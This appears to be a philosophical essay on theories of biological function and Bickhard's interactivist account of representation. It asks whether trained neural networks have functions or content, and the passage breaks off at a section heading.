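# Organizational theories of function, and whether trained networks have functions and content under them

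## What a theory of function has to explain, and the answers given before 1990

The function of a part is what the part is for. A heart is for pumping blood, and a kidney is for removing waste from it. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about what makes such statements true. One family of answers, organizational theories of function, holds that a part has a function because of what it now contributes to a system that keeps itself in existence, such as a living body, regardless of whether natural selection favoured the part's ancestors. Mark Bickhard's theory, interactivism, starts from a similar idea and uses it to give an account of representation, which is how a state inside a system can be about something and so be true or false. Both bear on artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI. Networks do many things that look like representing, but people build them, power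 them and repair the machines they run on, so it is unclear whether anything in them has a function or content of its own.

When organizational theories appeared in the 1990s, the debate about function already had two established positions. The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a noise. Doctors can diagnose disease by listening to the noise, but hardly anyone thinks that hearts are for making it. A theory of function has to explain why pumping blood is the heart's function and making noise is not.

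Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, give a theory of function two things to explain. The first is how pumping can explain why animals have hearts and why hearts have the structure they have, as it seems to, when the noise they make explains neither. This seems odd because pumping is an effect of the heart, and effects do not normally explain their causes. The second is why hearts are supposed to pump, so that something is wrong with a heart that pumps badly but not with one that pumps well and happens to be very quiet. Philosophers call this the normative side of function. Justin Garson, in a 2024 defence of the view that functions come from selection, takes it to mean only that a thing with a function can fail to perform it, and observes that much of medicine would make no sense without such failures.

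In their classic essays of 1959 and 1961, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel treated the question of why a part is there as a problem in logic. They wanted to deduce that an animal has a heart from what hearts do and other facts about the animal. Hempel saw that the deduction fails because a vertebrate needs circulation, but something other than a heart might circulate its blood. Nagel tried to repair the deduction by treating the part as a necessary condition of the result. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) pointed out that this fails too, since artificial pumps can keep blood moving, and the left kidney has a function even though it isn't necessary for removing waste as long as the right one works.

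### Wright's analysis and Boorse's counterexamples

Larry Wright gave up the deduction and looked for a causal history instead. His analysis, published in 1973 and restated in a book of 1976, has two clauses. To say that Z is the function of X is to say, first:

- *X is there because it does Z.* Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. They do not have hearts because hearts thump.

And second:

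- *Z is a consequence (or result) of X's being there.* A boulder may lie at the bottom of a hill because it rolls easily, but it does not roll easily as a result of lying there, so rolling is not its function.

Together the clauses describe a loop in which something X does helps to explain why X is there. This directly meets the first demand. The analysis is also broad, since Wright meant it to apply to artifacts as well as organs. Even for a heart, the word "because" can refer to two different histories. A particular heart is still here because it pumped a minute ago and so kept its owner alive. Hearts in general are here because the hearts of earlier animals pumped, and those animals had offspring. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, notes that Wright's wording covers both histories, and for that reason reads Wright as a precursor of the organizational theorists, who later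 built on the first.

Cummins objected that Wright relied on the word "because" without analyzing it. If there is a sense in which the heart is there because it pumps and not because it thumps, Cummins argued, that sense needs analysis as badly as "function" does. Christopher Boorse's counterexamples, published in 1976, were more damaging.

Suppose that a hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. Every scientist who comes to seal the leak breathes the gas and falls unconscious. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, since otherwise somebody would have fixed it, and knocking out scientists is a result of the leak's being there. Both of Wright's clauses hold, yet it would be absurd to say that the leak is *for* knocking out scientists, or that something has gone wrong with the leak if a scientist in a gas mask manages to close it. Boorse's other well-known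 case is obesity. Obesity makes people less active, and inactivity keeps them obese. So obesity persists partly because of the inactivity it causes, but it does not have the function of making anyone inactive.

The cases are effective because each contains a real causal loop of the kind Wright described. They seem to show that a thing can help to keep itself in existence without being for anything, which is awkward for any theory that starts from self-maintenance. Organizational theories have faced the same objection ever since, and a later counterexample is panic disorder, which also perpetuates itself.

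### Functions from selection

Karen Neander in 1983 and Ruth Millikan in 1984 independently proposed the same remedy, which was to specify what kind of history counts. On the selected-effects theory, the function of a part is the effect for which natural selection, or some process like it, favoured earlier parts of that kind. Garson's example is the zebra's stripes. Biting flies tend not to land on striped surfaces, so in the past striped zebras suffered less from flies than plainer ones and left more offspring. This is part of why zebras have stripes now. An effect of stripes therefore explains their presence today without any cause running backwards in time, because the stripes that deterred flies belonged to earlier zebras.

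Boorse's cases are then no longer counterexamples. The leak has no ancestors, so selection could not have favoured it for knocking out scientists. Obesity does recur from one generation to the next, but, as Neander argued, selection did not favour it for making people sedentary.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough version of the definition in two parts. An item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that performed F, in part because of the features copied, and if it exists because of those performances. An item also has the function F if the device that produced it has F as its own function and normally achieves F by making things of this sort. The first part covers hearts and instincts. The second extends the account to things that no process of biological copying produced, including new behaviour that an animal learns. Millikan holds that the definition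 as a whole also covers words, customs and artifacts.

This view easily explains failure. A heart's function depends on its history rather than its present condition, so a diseased heart that cannot pump can still have the function of pumping. Likewise, a can opener that cannot open cans is still for opening cans. Millikan regarded this account of failure as the view's chief advantage over any theory that considers only what a thing can do now.

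Millikan acknowledged a drawback of her definition. If a cloud of molecules came together by accident into an exact double of you, the double would have something in its chest that pumped blood exactly as your heart does. But that thing would have no function on Millikan's definition, because it wasn't copied from anything or produced by anything with a function. The double's scratching when it itched would have no purpose either. Most people find this hard to accept. Boorse, Nagel and Wright had also objected that William Harvey identified the heart's function in the seventeenth century, long before anyone knew about natural selection.

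Millikan answered both points in the same way. The definition is meant to say what functions turned out to be, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. Chemists likewise found that water is H2O, long after people had begun to speak competently about water. The double's heart is then like fool's gold, which looks like gold but has a different nature. (Neander preferred to defend the theory as an analysis of a concept, but of the concept that biologists use.) The comparison with water answers the point about Harvey well but is less effective for the double. Chemists could show that water's hidden structure explains how it behaves, whereas the double's heart behaves just like yours without the history. Later critics objected more generally that a history of selection makes no difference to how a system now works.

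### Functions from present contributions

Cummins had already proposed dropping the first demand. In his view, it rested on a confusion with artifacts. We can explain why a sundial has a pointer by saying that its shadow tells the time, because somebody put the pointer there for that reason. Nobody put hearts in vertebrates, and when we cite the heart's pumping, we explain how the animal does something else, such as carry oxygen and food to its tissues.

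Cummins thought that natural selection does not change this. Many protozoa (single-celled organisms) have a contractile vacuole, a small organ that in fresh water expels the excess water that seeps in. Some marine protozoa have one too, although they tend to lose water rather than take in too much. Whether a protozoan has a vacuole depends on the genetic plan it inherited, and mutations alter such plans regardless of what the altered structure will do. Selection only removes organisms with bad plans, so it can explain why the kind of protozoan that has vacuoles still exists, but not why those protozoa have vacuoles. Garson's more recent formulation avoids the objection by taking a function to explain why a trait occurs in the population at a frequency above zero. This seems to be a good reply, but it gives up something, because explaining how common hearts are does not quite explain why a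 particular heart is there.

Cummins's causal-role theory goes as follows. Take a system S that has some capacity, and an analysis A that explains the capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. A part *x* has the function of doing F in S, relative to A, just in case

- *x* is able to do F in S, and
- A adequately explains S's capacity partly by appeal to *x*'s ability to do F.

In the simplest case, an assembly line can produce a car because each station can perform one task and the tasks come in the right order. A station's function is the task we cite when we explain how the line produces a car. By the same reasoning, the heart's function is to pump and not to make noise, because no explanation worth giving of what the body can do makes use of the noise. The noise does contribute to the overall hum of the circulatory system, but producing that hum is hardly more sophisticated than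 producing the heart's noise. Cummins thought an analysis was more interesting the wider this gap in sophistication and the more complex the organization needed to bridge it. He accepted that whether it is appropriate to speak of functions is therefore a matter of degree.

Much scientific work does proceed in this way, and the theory can handle the accidental double, whose heart has the same role as yours. It has trouble with the second demand, because by the first condition a part that cannot do F does not have F as its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the example of a heart with a hole in its septum, which may circulate too little blood to sustain life. On Cummins's view, such a heart lacks the function of circulating enough blood, so it has not failed at anything. The theory is also very permissive. Millikan observed that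 it gives clouds the function of making rain, relative to an analysis of how the water cycle keeps soil moist, though clouds have no purpose. One can also analyse how a body falls ill and give functions to whatever contributes to the illness. Defenders of the theory often accept these results, since they never promised an account of purpose.

Others tried to keep Cummins's focus on the present while narrowing which capacities count as functions. Boorse counted only contributions to a system's goals, which for organisms are survival and reproduction. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter suggested in 1987 that a part has a function when it gives its owner a propensity to survive better. Mossio and colleagues object that both accounts count too many things as functions. A goal is usually defined as a state toward which a system tends to return, and this definition also fits physical systems that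 merely settle into equilibrium. The propensity account gives every part an indefinite list of functions, because for almost any effect of a part one can imagine a situation, even in the animal's natural habitat, in which that effect would help the animal survive.

### Content, error and trained networks

Whether a theory of function has room for failure matters a good deal outside biology, because many philosophers want to use function to explain representation. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that do so. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it, and some state of its visual system sets off the snap. Suppose that frogs have this mechanism because, in their ancestors, states of that type led the tongue to flies. Then the state is for guiding the tongue to a fly, and on a teleosemantic theory it represents that a fly is there. Now someone flicks a lead pellet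 past the frog. The same state occurs, the tongue shoots out, and the frog swallows lead. The function of the state has not changed, so neither has its content, and this time the content is false. (Teleosemanticists disagree about whether the content is really *fly*, or *food*, or *small dark moving thing*. On the last reading the frog has made no mistake.)

Explaining error in terms of function requires a standard that a state can fail to meet. Causal-role functions do not supply one, since an analysis of how the frog snaps at small dark things treats the fly and the pellet alike. If the aim is to explain representation in general, the standard also cannot come from what somebody intends the state to do, because intentions already represent something. Garson notes this circularity and adds that selection is not the only possible foundation for teleosemantics. Any theory of function that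 allows for failure and does not presuppose minds is a candidate.

These choices matter in a new way for trained networks. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. At first the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. A training procedure then runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is lower the closer the output is to what the developers want. For each weight *w*, the procedure calculates how the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the new weight is *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w*), where η sets the size of the step. After many steps the developers usually stop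 and hold the weights fixed, so the model's later answers, right or wrong, don't change them. When the model is used, chips carry out the arithmetic, and people supply the electricity and replace the chips that break.

It is fairly clear how to begin applying either of the older theories to a trained network. Cummins's definition applies once someone explains what a network can do by citing what its parts do. A selected-effects theorist can ask whether training resembles selection closely enough to confer functions, or whether the network gets them from the people who made it. It is harder to see how to apply a theory that ties function to self-maintenance. A heart helps keep alive the body that keeps it alive, and if it stops pumping, it soon decays with the rest of the body. A network's weights do not decay when its answers are bad. Someone may delete them, or keep them and pay for the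 electricity because the answers are good. It is therefore unclear whether any part of the network helps to keep itself in existence, in the sense such a theory requires, or whether only the people around it do that.

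## Function as a contribution to a process's own persistence, 1993 to 2002

A part can help keep a thing in existence only if the thing needs help. A rock lasts without any outside supply until something hits it hard enough to break it, but a flame needs a steady supply of fuel and oxygen and soon goes out under a jar. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Bickhard built a theory of function on this contrast. Atoms and molecules, in Bickhard's terms, sit in an energy well, because disrupting them takes energy from outside. Flames and living things are far from equilibrium. If the flow of energy and matter through them stops, they reach equilibrium, where nothing more happens, and cease to exist.

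Some processes of this sort depend on outside help to stay far from equilibrium. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, gives the example of a vat into which pumps continuously feed chemicals. A candle flame is partly what Bickhard calls self-maintaining, because burning helps to maintain the conditions that burning requires. Its heat melts the wax, which soaks up the wick, where the heat turns it into the vapour that burns. The hot gas rises and carries away the waste, and fresh air flows in with more oxygen. The burning also keeps the temperature high enough to ignite more vapour. The self-maintenance is only partial because the flame did not make the candle and cannot replace it.

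The flame also can do nothing but burn, even when the wax runs low. Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium, an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell. The bacterium swims as long as it is heading toward more sugar. If it is heading toward less, it stops and tumbles, which points it in a new direction, and then it can swim again. Swimming helps keep the bacterium alive only when it leads toward food, so the bacterium needs both activities and a way of switching between them that depends on the conditions it encounters.

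Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its own ability to maintain itself when conditions change. A flame survives within a certain range of conditions and dies outside it. The bacterium has a range for each of its activities, and by switching it can survive across all of them together. (Bickhard also finds the beginnings of representation in this kind of switching, since the bacterium can switch to an activity that turns out not to help.)

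### Serving a function and having one

In Bickhard's basic definition, something serves a function for a far-from-equilibrium system insofar as it contributes to keeping that system in existence. The draught of air around a candle serves a function for the flame, and a beating heart serves one for an animal. The 1993 version was broader. It counted as a function any effect of a pattern that made the pattern more likely to exist in future, whether because the same instance lasted longer or because new instances appeared. It therefore applied even to molecules that speed up the production of molecules like themselves.

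Bickhard finds a normative standard even in a candle flame, because a contribution to the flame succeeds or fails relative to the process it supports. Whether it succeeds affects what happens next, even if nobody is there to judge it. A rock has no such standard, because nothing has to keep happening for it to remain a rock. Bickhard does not hold that flames ought to continue or that stability is good in itself.

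This distinguishes helping from not helping, but the distinction is weak, and a great many things help. Suppose a doctor hears a murmur in a patient's heart and operates in time. The noise has then contributed to keeping the patient alive, so it seems to have served a function, although hearts are not for making noise. Bickhard acknowledges that accidental contributions are a challenge for the theory and leaves them to another work.

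Part of the answer may be the distinction between serving a function and having one. Selected-effects theorists start by explaining what it is to have a function. A kidney has the function of filtering blood because of its ancestry, and it serves that function whenever it succeeds in filtering. On this view, nothing can serve a function unless something has it. Bickhard starts with serving, and holds that a function can be served before anything has it. He then explains having a function in terms of what other parts of the system depend on.

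On this definition, a part has a function when the rest of the system presupposes that the part will serve it. "Presuppose" is used here in a non-mental sense: one process presupposes another part of the system when it cannot do its work, or cannot do it as well, unless that part does its own. For example, cells need food and oxygen, and blood can deliver them only if it stays in the vessels and keeps moving. The delivery therefore presupposes that the vessels are supporting the circulation, which is why the vessels have that function. The blood will not move unless something at the location of the heart pumps it, so the heart has the function of pumping.

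This partly explains how an organ can fail to perform its function. If the heart falters, the cells still need blood, so pumping is still the heart's function. The definition also seems to explain why making a murmur is not a function of the heart. The noise can be useful on occasion, but no other process in the body depends on it.

The definition is less clear about which parts share a function. In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), Wayne Christensen and Bickhard point out that the heart does not move blood through the legs unaided. Walking helps, and passengers who sit still through a long flight can develop clots. By Bickhard's definition, pumping blood would seem to be a function of the calf muscles also, since the circulation works less well without them. Christensen and Bickhard did not think it mattered much whether it was one. They set aside the question of what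 it is for a part to have a function, and even allowed that a history of selection might have some role in settling it.

The account aims to describe how processes depend on one another. In a simple case, a system has three processes, A, B and C, each of which needs the output of the other two. Each can continue only while the other two stay within certain limits, and only within some range of surroundings. Real organisms are far more complicated, but the pattern is similar. The heart moves the fluid that supplies the cells, and the activity of the cells keeps the heart beating and powers the movements by which an animal breathes and finds food. On this view, the basic kind of dysfunction is an unmet requirement. When a heart stops, the fundamental trouble is that cells no longer get the transport they need, and whether the heart is failing to do what selection favoured hearts for doing is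 secondary.

Christensen and Bickhard call a system *autonomous* if it holds together as a whole and does work that helps produce the conditions for doing that work. They use this definition to avoid a circularity in earlier theories of goals, which tended to define goals by feedback and feedback by goals. Holding together and doing work can each occur without the other. A rock holds together, but it does no work to repair itself when it chips, and splitting it gives two smaller rocks. A cell repairs itself, and it usually dies if cut at an arbitrary point. Requiring work also rules out things that merely settle into equilibrium, such as a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The category is still broad, and Christensen and Bickhard include species and cities in it.

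### Is a history of selection idle, or circular?

If function is a matter of present contributions, the selected-effects theory is wrong, and Christensen and Bickhard give two arguments for where it goes wrong. One is that it gives functions no causal role. Bickhard illustrates this with a lion that suddenly comes into existence and happens to match a lion in the zoo molecule for molecule. Like Millikan's accidental human double, it has organs without functions on the selected-effects theory, though it digests, breathes and hunts just as the zoo lion does. On that theory, therefore, having a function makes no difference to what a lion does.

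The problem also arises in ordinary cases. When an organ first does something useful, selection has not yet had time to favour it for that. The early contribution may be exactly like the later one, yet under a selection-based theory only the later one counts as performing a function.

A selected-effects theorist can reply that selection is as causal as anything in biology, and that many respectable scientific explanations also cite causes far back in time. Christensen and Bickhard anticipate this reply and accept that distant causes can explain how a heart came to be as it is. They object to saying that the heart's function *consists in* that history, because the function would then be no part of the heart's present condition and would have no effects of its own. In *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, a variant of the same paper, they write that such functions are "not constituted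 in current state".

This seems right, but it is not obviously a fault. A footprint in mud and a hollow of exactly the same shape made by rain hold water equally well. Knowing that one is a footprint helps explain how it got there but doesn't help predict what it will do next. Many selected-effects theorists likewise want functions to explain why hearts are there, so they can accept that a heart's function does not help it pump.

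The argument matters more to anyone who wants function to explain how a system works now. It would be awkward, for instance, if the content of an animal's perceptions depended on a kind of function that could make no difference to its behaviour. Bickhard's own notion does better, because two lions in the same surroundings can differ in which functions their organs serve only if they also differ in what those organs are doing. Even here, the heart's pumping keeps the lion alive, and the fact that the pumping also counts as serving a function has no further effect.

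The other argument is that the selected-effects theory is circular. Suppose a mutation gave some ancient animal a light-sensitive patch of skin, and the animal escaped predators by reacting to their shadows. Selection could favour the patch only because it was useful. But calling it useful means that it was good for the animal in some way, which is already a normative claim. Selection therefore presupposes norms, so explaining all biological norms by selection is circular. Bickhard had made a related point in 1993. If present functions always depend on the functions of earlier systems, there must have been some earliest system with functions, and the theory must include an account of how that system got them.

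The natural reply is that "useful" is only shorthand. For selection to occur, the patch must cause the animals that have it to leave more offspring than those without it. This is a causal fact of the sort Cummins's causal-role theory describes, and it isn't normative. The norms appear once selection has taken place. This reply also stops the regress, because the first light-sensitive patch could be selected for its effects without already having a function.

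Christensen and Bickhard answer that this objection assumes a sharp line between how a system is organized and how it is supposed to be organized, which they reject. In their view, norms are the limits within which each part must operate if the whole is to survive, and these limits are part of the organization itself. On this view, someone who describes the patch's causal contribution to the animal's survival has already described a norm, whatever they call it.

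The argument still does not seem to show that selected-effects theorists contradict themselves. It would need premises that they accept, and they do not accept that contributing to survival is enough for a norm. Many of them hold that a norm requires the possibility of failure. If the first light-sensitive patch had not responded to a shadow, the animal would have been unlucky, but it is hard to see what the patch would have failed at.

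A trait can also be selected without being useful in Christensen and Bickhard's sense. A trait that shortens an animal's life can spread if it brings enough extra offspring. They might say that such a trait serves the species, which they also regard as autonomous, but a trait can spread within a species without making the species more likely to last.

Christensen and Bickhard also make a more practical complaint, that the selected-effects theory does not give medicine a way to judge how serious a failure is. Heart failure kills, while mild short sight may hardly matter, yet the theory classes both as failures to do what selection favoured. A short-sighted monkey may find less fruit and misread its companions' intentions, or it may get by through listening carefully and watching how the others react to predators. Failures could be ranked by how strongly selection acted on the trait in the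 past, but, as Christensen and Bickhard observe, the definition does not mention this, and the ranking would not show how badly off a particular monkey is. Their own approach sensibly measures severity by how many other processes depend on the one that has failed. A selected-effects theorist can still leave severity to physiology and use the history of selection to explain what makes something a failure at all. Dividing the work this way would not refute the theory, and it is close to what Christensen and Bickhard themselves allow when they leave room for selection in an account of having a function.

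### Schlosser's and McLaughlin's versions

Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin developed similar theories in these years, but they stayed closer to Wright's question of why a part is there. Schlosser's *Self-re-production and functionality* (1998) starts from the observation that people generally ascribe functions according to a trait's current role, whatever its origin. Schlosser hyphenates "re-production" to mark it as a technical term. A trait re-produces itself if it helps cause its own continued presence in the same body or the presence of another trait of the same type in a new body.

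Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, reproduce the full definition. It applies to systems that stay stable over some period by passing through recurring states. Within that period, F is a function of X just in case

- X at time *t* is directly necessary, under certain circumstances, for F at the later time *t* + *x*,
- F at *t* + *x* is indirectly necessary, under certain circumstances, for X at the still later time *t* + *x* + *y*, and
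- the causal relations between them are complex.

A beating heart is necessary for blood to flow a moment later, and that flow is necessary for the rest of the body to maintain the heart. Semen also fits, because it is necessary for fertilizing an egg, and fertilization is necessary for there to be semen again, in another organism. The words "under certain circumstances" avoid the problem that Hempel and Nagel had with necessity, because a heart is necessary in a body that has no other pump.

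Schlosser added the third condition because he recognized that, without it, the leak in Boorse's hose would have the function of knocking out scientists. Garson takes Schlosser's "complexity" to mean that the system can get back to the same state by different routes, depending on the conditions. For example, a mimic octopus can imitate a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake, whereas a leak can only give off gas. Garson suggests on Schlosser's behalf that a moth's camouflage also meets the condition, though it might seem as simple as the leak because all it does is make the moth hard to see. A moth that escapes being eaten can go on to find food and mates in many different ways, so the route by which its colouring persists is complex.

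Schlosser's condition resembles Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance, but Schlosser holds that a system without alternatives has no functions at all. For Bickhard, a flame is already enough for functions to be served, and the ability to switch between activities is a further development. Schlosser's condition would exclude the candle flame along with the hose, though Garson later argued that it does not exclude panic disorder.

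Both the definition and the condition leave open whether a trait has a function if it maintains itself at the expense of the body. Saborido and colleagues raise the case of cancer. A growing tumour promotes its own existence through a complicated web of causes, so a theory that requires only that a trait re-produce itself may have to give it a function. Bickhard and Christensen avoid this result more easily because they ask what a part contributes to the organism as a whole.

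In *What Functions Explain* (2001), McLaughlin proposes that the function of X is Y only if X does or enables Y in some system, Y is good for that system, and by being good for it Y contributes to producing or re-producing X. A tumour's growth is not good for the patient, so it is not a function unless the tumour counts as a system with a good of its own.

Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, explains why McLaughlin needs both the benefit and the feedback. The Earth's motion around the Sun benefits plants, but the Earth does not exist because plants benefit, so circling the Sun is not its function. Feedback without benefit is not enough either. A stick floating down a stream may lodge against a rock and create a backwash that holds it there, which helps the stick keep creating the backwash. Yet nobody thinks that creating a backwash is the stick's function. Likewise,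 the leak in Boorse's case does not benefit the hose, because a hose cannot be well or badly off.

McLaughlin's theory requires feedback from the past to the present, while Schlosser's looks ahead to what a trait's effects will bring about. On Schlosser's definition, the duplicate lion's heart could have a function at once, but on McLaughlin's it would have none until it had pumped for a while and so helped to keep itself going. That is a much shorter history than the selected-effects theory requires, but until then two lions identical in every molecule would still differ in their functions, and Christensen and Bickhard's charge of idleness would apply to McLaughlin's theory too.

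McLaughlin's account of what it means for a system to have a good begins with the way an organism stays the same organism by constantly replacing its own material. If it stops doing this, it dies. Re-producing itself is therefore its characteristic activity, as cutting is a knife's. Sharpening a knife is good for its cutting but wears the blade away, so what is good for the activity may not preserve the knife. An organism's characteristic activity, however, is its continuing to exist, so McLaughlin concludes that whatever is good for the activity is good for the organism. This also ends a regress that would otherwise arise, in which a part is good for an organ, the organ is good for a body, and the body has to be good for something else.

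Holt finds a gap in the last step. As a matter of causal fact, circulation helps an organism preserve itself. But this is good *for the organism* only if preservation is good for the organism, and McLaughlin seems to assume that it is rather than derive it from how organisms work. If preservation is good for anything that re-produces itself, it is hard to restrict this good to living things. A candle flame draws in oxygen, turns wax into fuel and continually replaces the matter it consists of, so it would also have a good, and its parts could have functions. To deny this, McLaughlin would need a further reason why continuing to exist is good for a bacterium but not for a flame.

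## Representation as anticipation of what an action will bring, 1993 to 2016

Many theories of representation begin with a relation between a state in the head and a thing in the world. On these theories, a state of the visual system represents a table because tables cause it, because it carries information about tables, or because its structure matches that of a table. Bickhard calls these theories *encodingism*, because they treat mental states as a code for things outside. In 1993 he offered an alternative, *interactivism*, which begins with what an organism can do next. On this theory, to represent is to anticipate which interactions with the surroundings are possible and how they would turn out. The representation is false if the interactions would not turn out as anticipated.

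### Why codes cannot come first

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S. The code is useful because dots can be sent down a telegraph wire and letters cannot, but it works only for people who already know the dots, the letters and how they match. The dots get their content from the letter. Bickhard concludes that codes cannot be the basic kind of representation, since a creature that had only codes would have no other representations to give them content. There were no representations just after the Big Bang and there are some now, so at least one kind must have arisen from things that did not represent.

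The argument is meant to cover natural signs as well as conventions like Morse code. Physicists count neutrinos in a detector down a mine, and the count varies with nuclear fusion in the sun without anyone having agreed that it should. Still, the count is informative about the sun only to people who already know about neutrinos, fusion and the connection between them. Activity in the optic nerve likewise varies with what is in front of the eye, but an animal could not find out from the activity alone what it varies with, or that it varies with anything.

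There are also too many causal relations to choose from. If a table causes some activity in your brain, so do the light in front of your eyes, the electrons in the table's surface, the table as it was a moment ago, the tree it came from and the sunlight that fed the tree. The chain goes back to the Big Bang, and a causal theory has to explain why you see the table rather than any other cause in the chain.

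Jerry Fodor proposed a way to decide what a state represents. On a dark night, a horse may set off the state that you normally go into when you see a cow. Fodor argued that horses can do this only because cows do, whereas cows would set off the state even if horses never did. So the state represents cows, and going into it when you see a horse is an error. Bickhard replies with the example of a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter, one of the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. The poison can dock on a cell's receptor only because the receptor fits the transmitter, whereas the transmitter's docking doesn't depend on the poison. This has the pattern Fodor described, but the cell is only malfunctioning and has not misrepresented anything.

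The counterexample is good, but the argument from Morse code is less decisive. On Fodor's view, the causal relation gives the state its content whether or not anyone knows about the relation, so an animal does not have to read its own nerve activity as a code. To rule out this view, Bickhard needs the further premise that content must in some way be available to the creature that has it.

### Two criteria, and the case against Millikan and Dretske

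Bickhard supplies this premise as two criteria for a theory of representation. One, *system-detectable error*, requires that an organism be able to discover, at least occasionally and fallibly, that one of its own representations is false. Bickhard argues that animals must be able to detect some of their errors, because they correct their behaviour and learn from mistakes, and that any theory that makes this impossible is therefore wrong. Sceptics have long argued that nobody can detect such errors, because you would have to step outside your own mind to compare your representations with the world.

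The other criterion is that content must be internal to the representation. A relation is internal to a thing if the thing could not be what it is without that relation, as an arc of a circle could not be that arc if it had a different centre. "Internal" here does not mean "inside the head". The meaning of three dots is external, because the same dots could have meant something else or nothing. If all content were external, an interpreter would have to add it and interpret it, but the interpreter's own representations would also need content from somewhere, and so on without end.

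Bickhard argues that Millikan's theory, on which content depends on what selection favoured in an animal's ancestors, fails both tests. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a frog could have the same internal states without the history, so the content is external to the states. The frog also knows nothing about its ancestors. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard asks how it could compare the history of its fly-representations with the pebble that has just set one off. Even a frog that knew the history would need an independent way of representing the pebble to make the comparison, and the theory was supposed to explain that ability.

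Fred Dretske's 1988 theory replaces evolution with learning. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on, because the light has usually meant that food was available. On Dretske's view, the state that registers the light came to control the pressing because of what it indicated about food, and so it represents that food is available. Bickhard objects, as he does to Millikan, that the content lies in a past the animal has no access to. He also argues that the "because" cannot be causal, since the rat has no access to the correlation between the light and the food, and so the correlation cannot affect anything in the rat. Only an observer who could see both the rat and its surroundings could cite the correlation, and then the observer's representations would need explaining.

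This last objection seems mistaken. A correlation is a pattern of events, and the events have effects. The light usually came on when there was food, so pressing after the light usually brought food, and each meal strengthened the habit even if the rat knew nothing about the correlation.

The complaint about access is harder to assess. On Millikan's theory, a frog might still taste a pebble and spit it out, responding to an error without consulting its ancestry. Bickhard could answer that the frog has noticed only that the snap went badly, not that a content fixed by history was false. But on Bickhard's own theory, too, organisms find errors through their consequences. In *Interactive Knowing*, Bickhard grants that we cannot compare a representation directly with the world and can only check what follows from it. Bickhard thinks it matters that these consequences occur inside the organism,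 because it would have to represent an outside consequence in order to check it, whereas an internal one can affect its later behaviour directly.

### How an anticipation can be true or false

The positive theory can be set out in four steps, using the frog.

1. *An interaction ends in one of several internal states.* The frog's visual system responds to its surroundings and ends up in, say, state A or state B. This sorts the surroundings into two types, but the frog does not yet represent anything about either.
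2. *The state indicates which further interactions are possible.* Frogs are so organized, by birth or by learning, that state A makes available the option of flicking the tongue in a certain way and eating.
3. *The indication presupposes something about the surroundings.* Flicking will lead to eating only if, for example, there is something edible within reach.
4. *Acting on the indication can show that it was false.* If the frog flicks its tongue and does not end up in the state that eating would produce, then something it presupposed was not so.

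Step 1 concerns what Bickhard calls contact, and content comes in only with steps 2 and 3. Textbooks that describe the senses as encoding lines or frequencies confuse the two, in Bickhard's view. The senses tell one kind of situation from another, which an animal needs in order to set up the right anticipations, but what it represents is what it could do. (Bickhard put the trained networks of the 1990s in the same category as the senses.)

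The explanation would be circular if the frog had to represent the action and its outcome to anticipate them. *Interaction and Representation* therefore borrows from computing the idea of a pointer, which leads to a stored procedure without describing it. One pointer could lead to the procedure that controls the tongue, and another to the internal state in which the action should end. Whether or not the frog then enters that state can influence what it does next.

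A pebble flying past has the same effect on the frog's eye as a fly, so the frog enters state A, snaps and catches the pebble. According to Bickhard, the frog represents "potentialities for tongue-flicking-and-eating, not flies", so its error is to treat the situation as one in which it could flick its tongue and eat.

This avoids having to decide whether the frog's state means *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*, but it raises a similar question about which internal state counts as having eaten. If it is the feeling of something going down, a frog that swallows the pebble has made no mistake. If it is a state that only digestion produces, the frog has made a mistake but may detect it too late to connect it with the snap. One could try to settle this by finding out which internal states change how the frog snaps in future, but the question would stay open for frogs that never change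 how they snap.

Simpler organisms have no options to choose from. When the sugar-seeking bacterium finds that it is heading toward more sugar, it just keeps swimming. Bickhard, in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, holds that even this presupposes that the surroundings meet whatever conditions would make swimming appropriate. Suppose the water contains no sugar, but does contain a sweetener that fits the bacterium's sugar receptors and cannot nourish it. The bacterium swims toward the sweetener just as it would toward sugar. Its presupposition is false, but everything inside it goes on as usual, at least until it runs short of energy. On Bickhard's account, then, the bacterium is in error and cannot detect the error.

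Bickhard counts a bacterium's tumbling when the concentration falls as an elementary case of system-detectable error, because the bacterium detects that it is going the wrong way and changes what it does.

None of this looks much like representing an object, so Bickhard builds up to objects by linking anticipations together. A frog may have two flies within reach, a worm somewhere else and the shadow of a hawk overhead, so its anticipations branch. They are also conditional, because even when there is no fly, the frog would set up a certain option if one appeared. In animals that can learn and remember enough, one action can make another possible, as opening the refrigerator lets a person take out a drink. The result is a web of possible actions that the animal has to keep updating as things change.

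A child's toy block corresponds to a part of such a web. The child can look at the front, turn the block over to see the back, chew it or drop it. This part of the web is special in two ways. The child can get from any of these possibilities to any other, for instance from seeing one side to seeing another by turning the block. The whole set also survives many changes, though not burning the block. If someone puts the block in the toy box next door, the child can still do all the same things with it after walking there and opening the lid.

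Bickhard, in *Interactivism*, takes this model from Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops. Piaget had also argued that our representations cannot be copies of the world, because we would already have to know the world to copy it. The model helps explain how a child can keep track of a block that is out of sight. It also allows for mistakes. If the child opens the toy box and the block is gone, the child finds out that the anticipation was false.

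### What makes a failed anticipation an error

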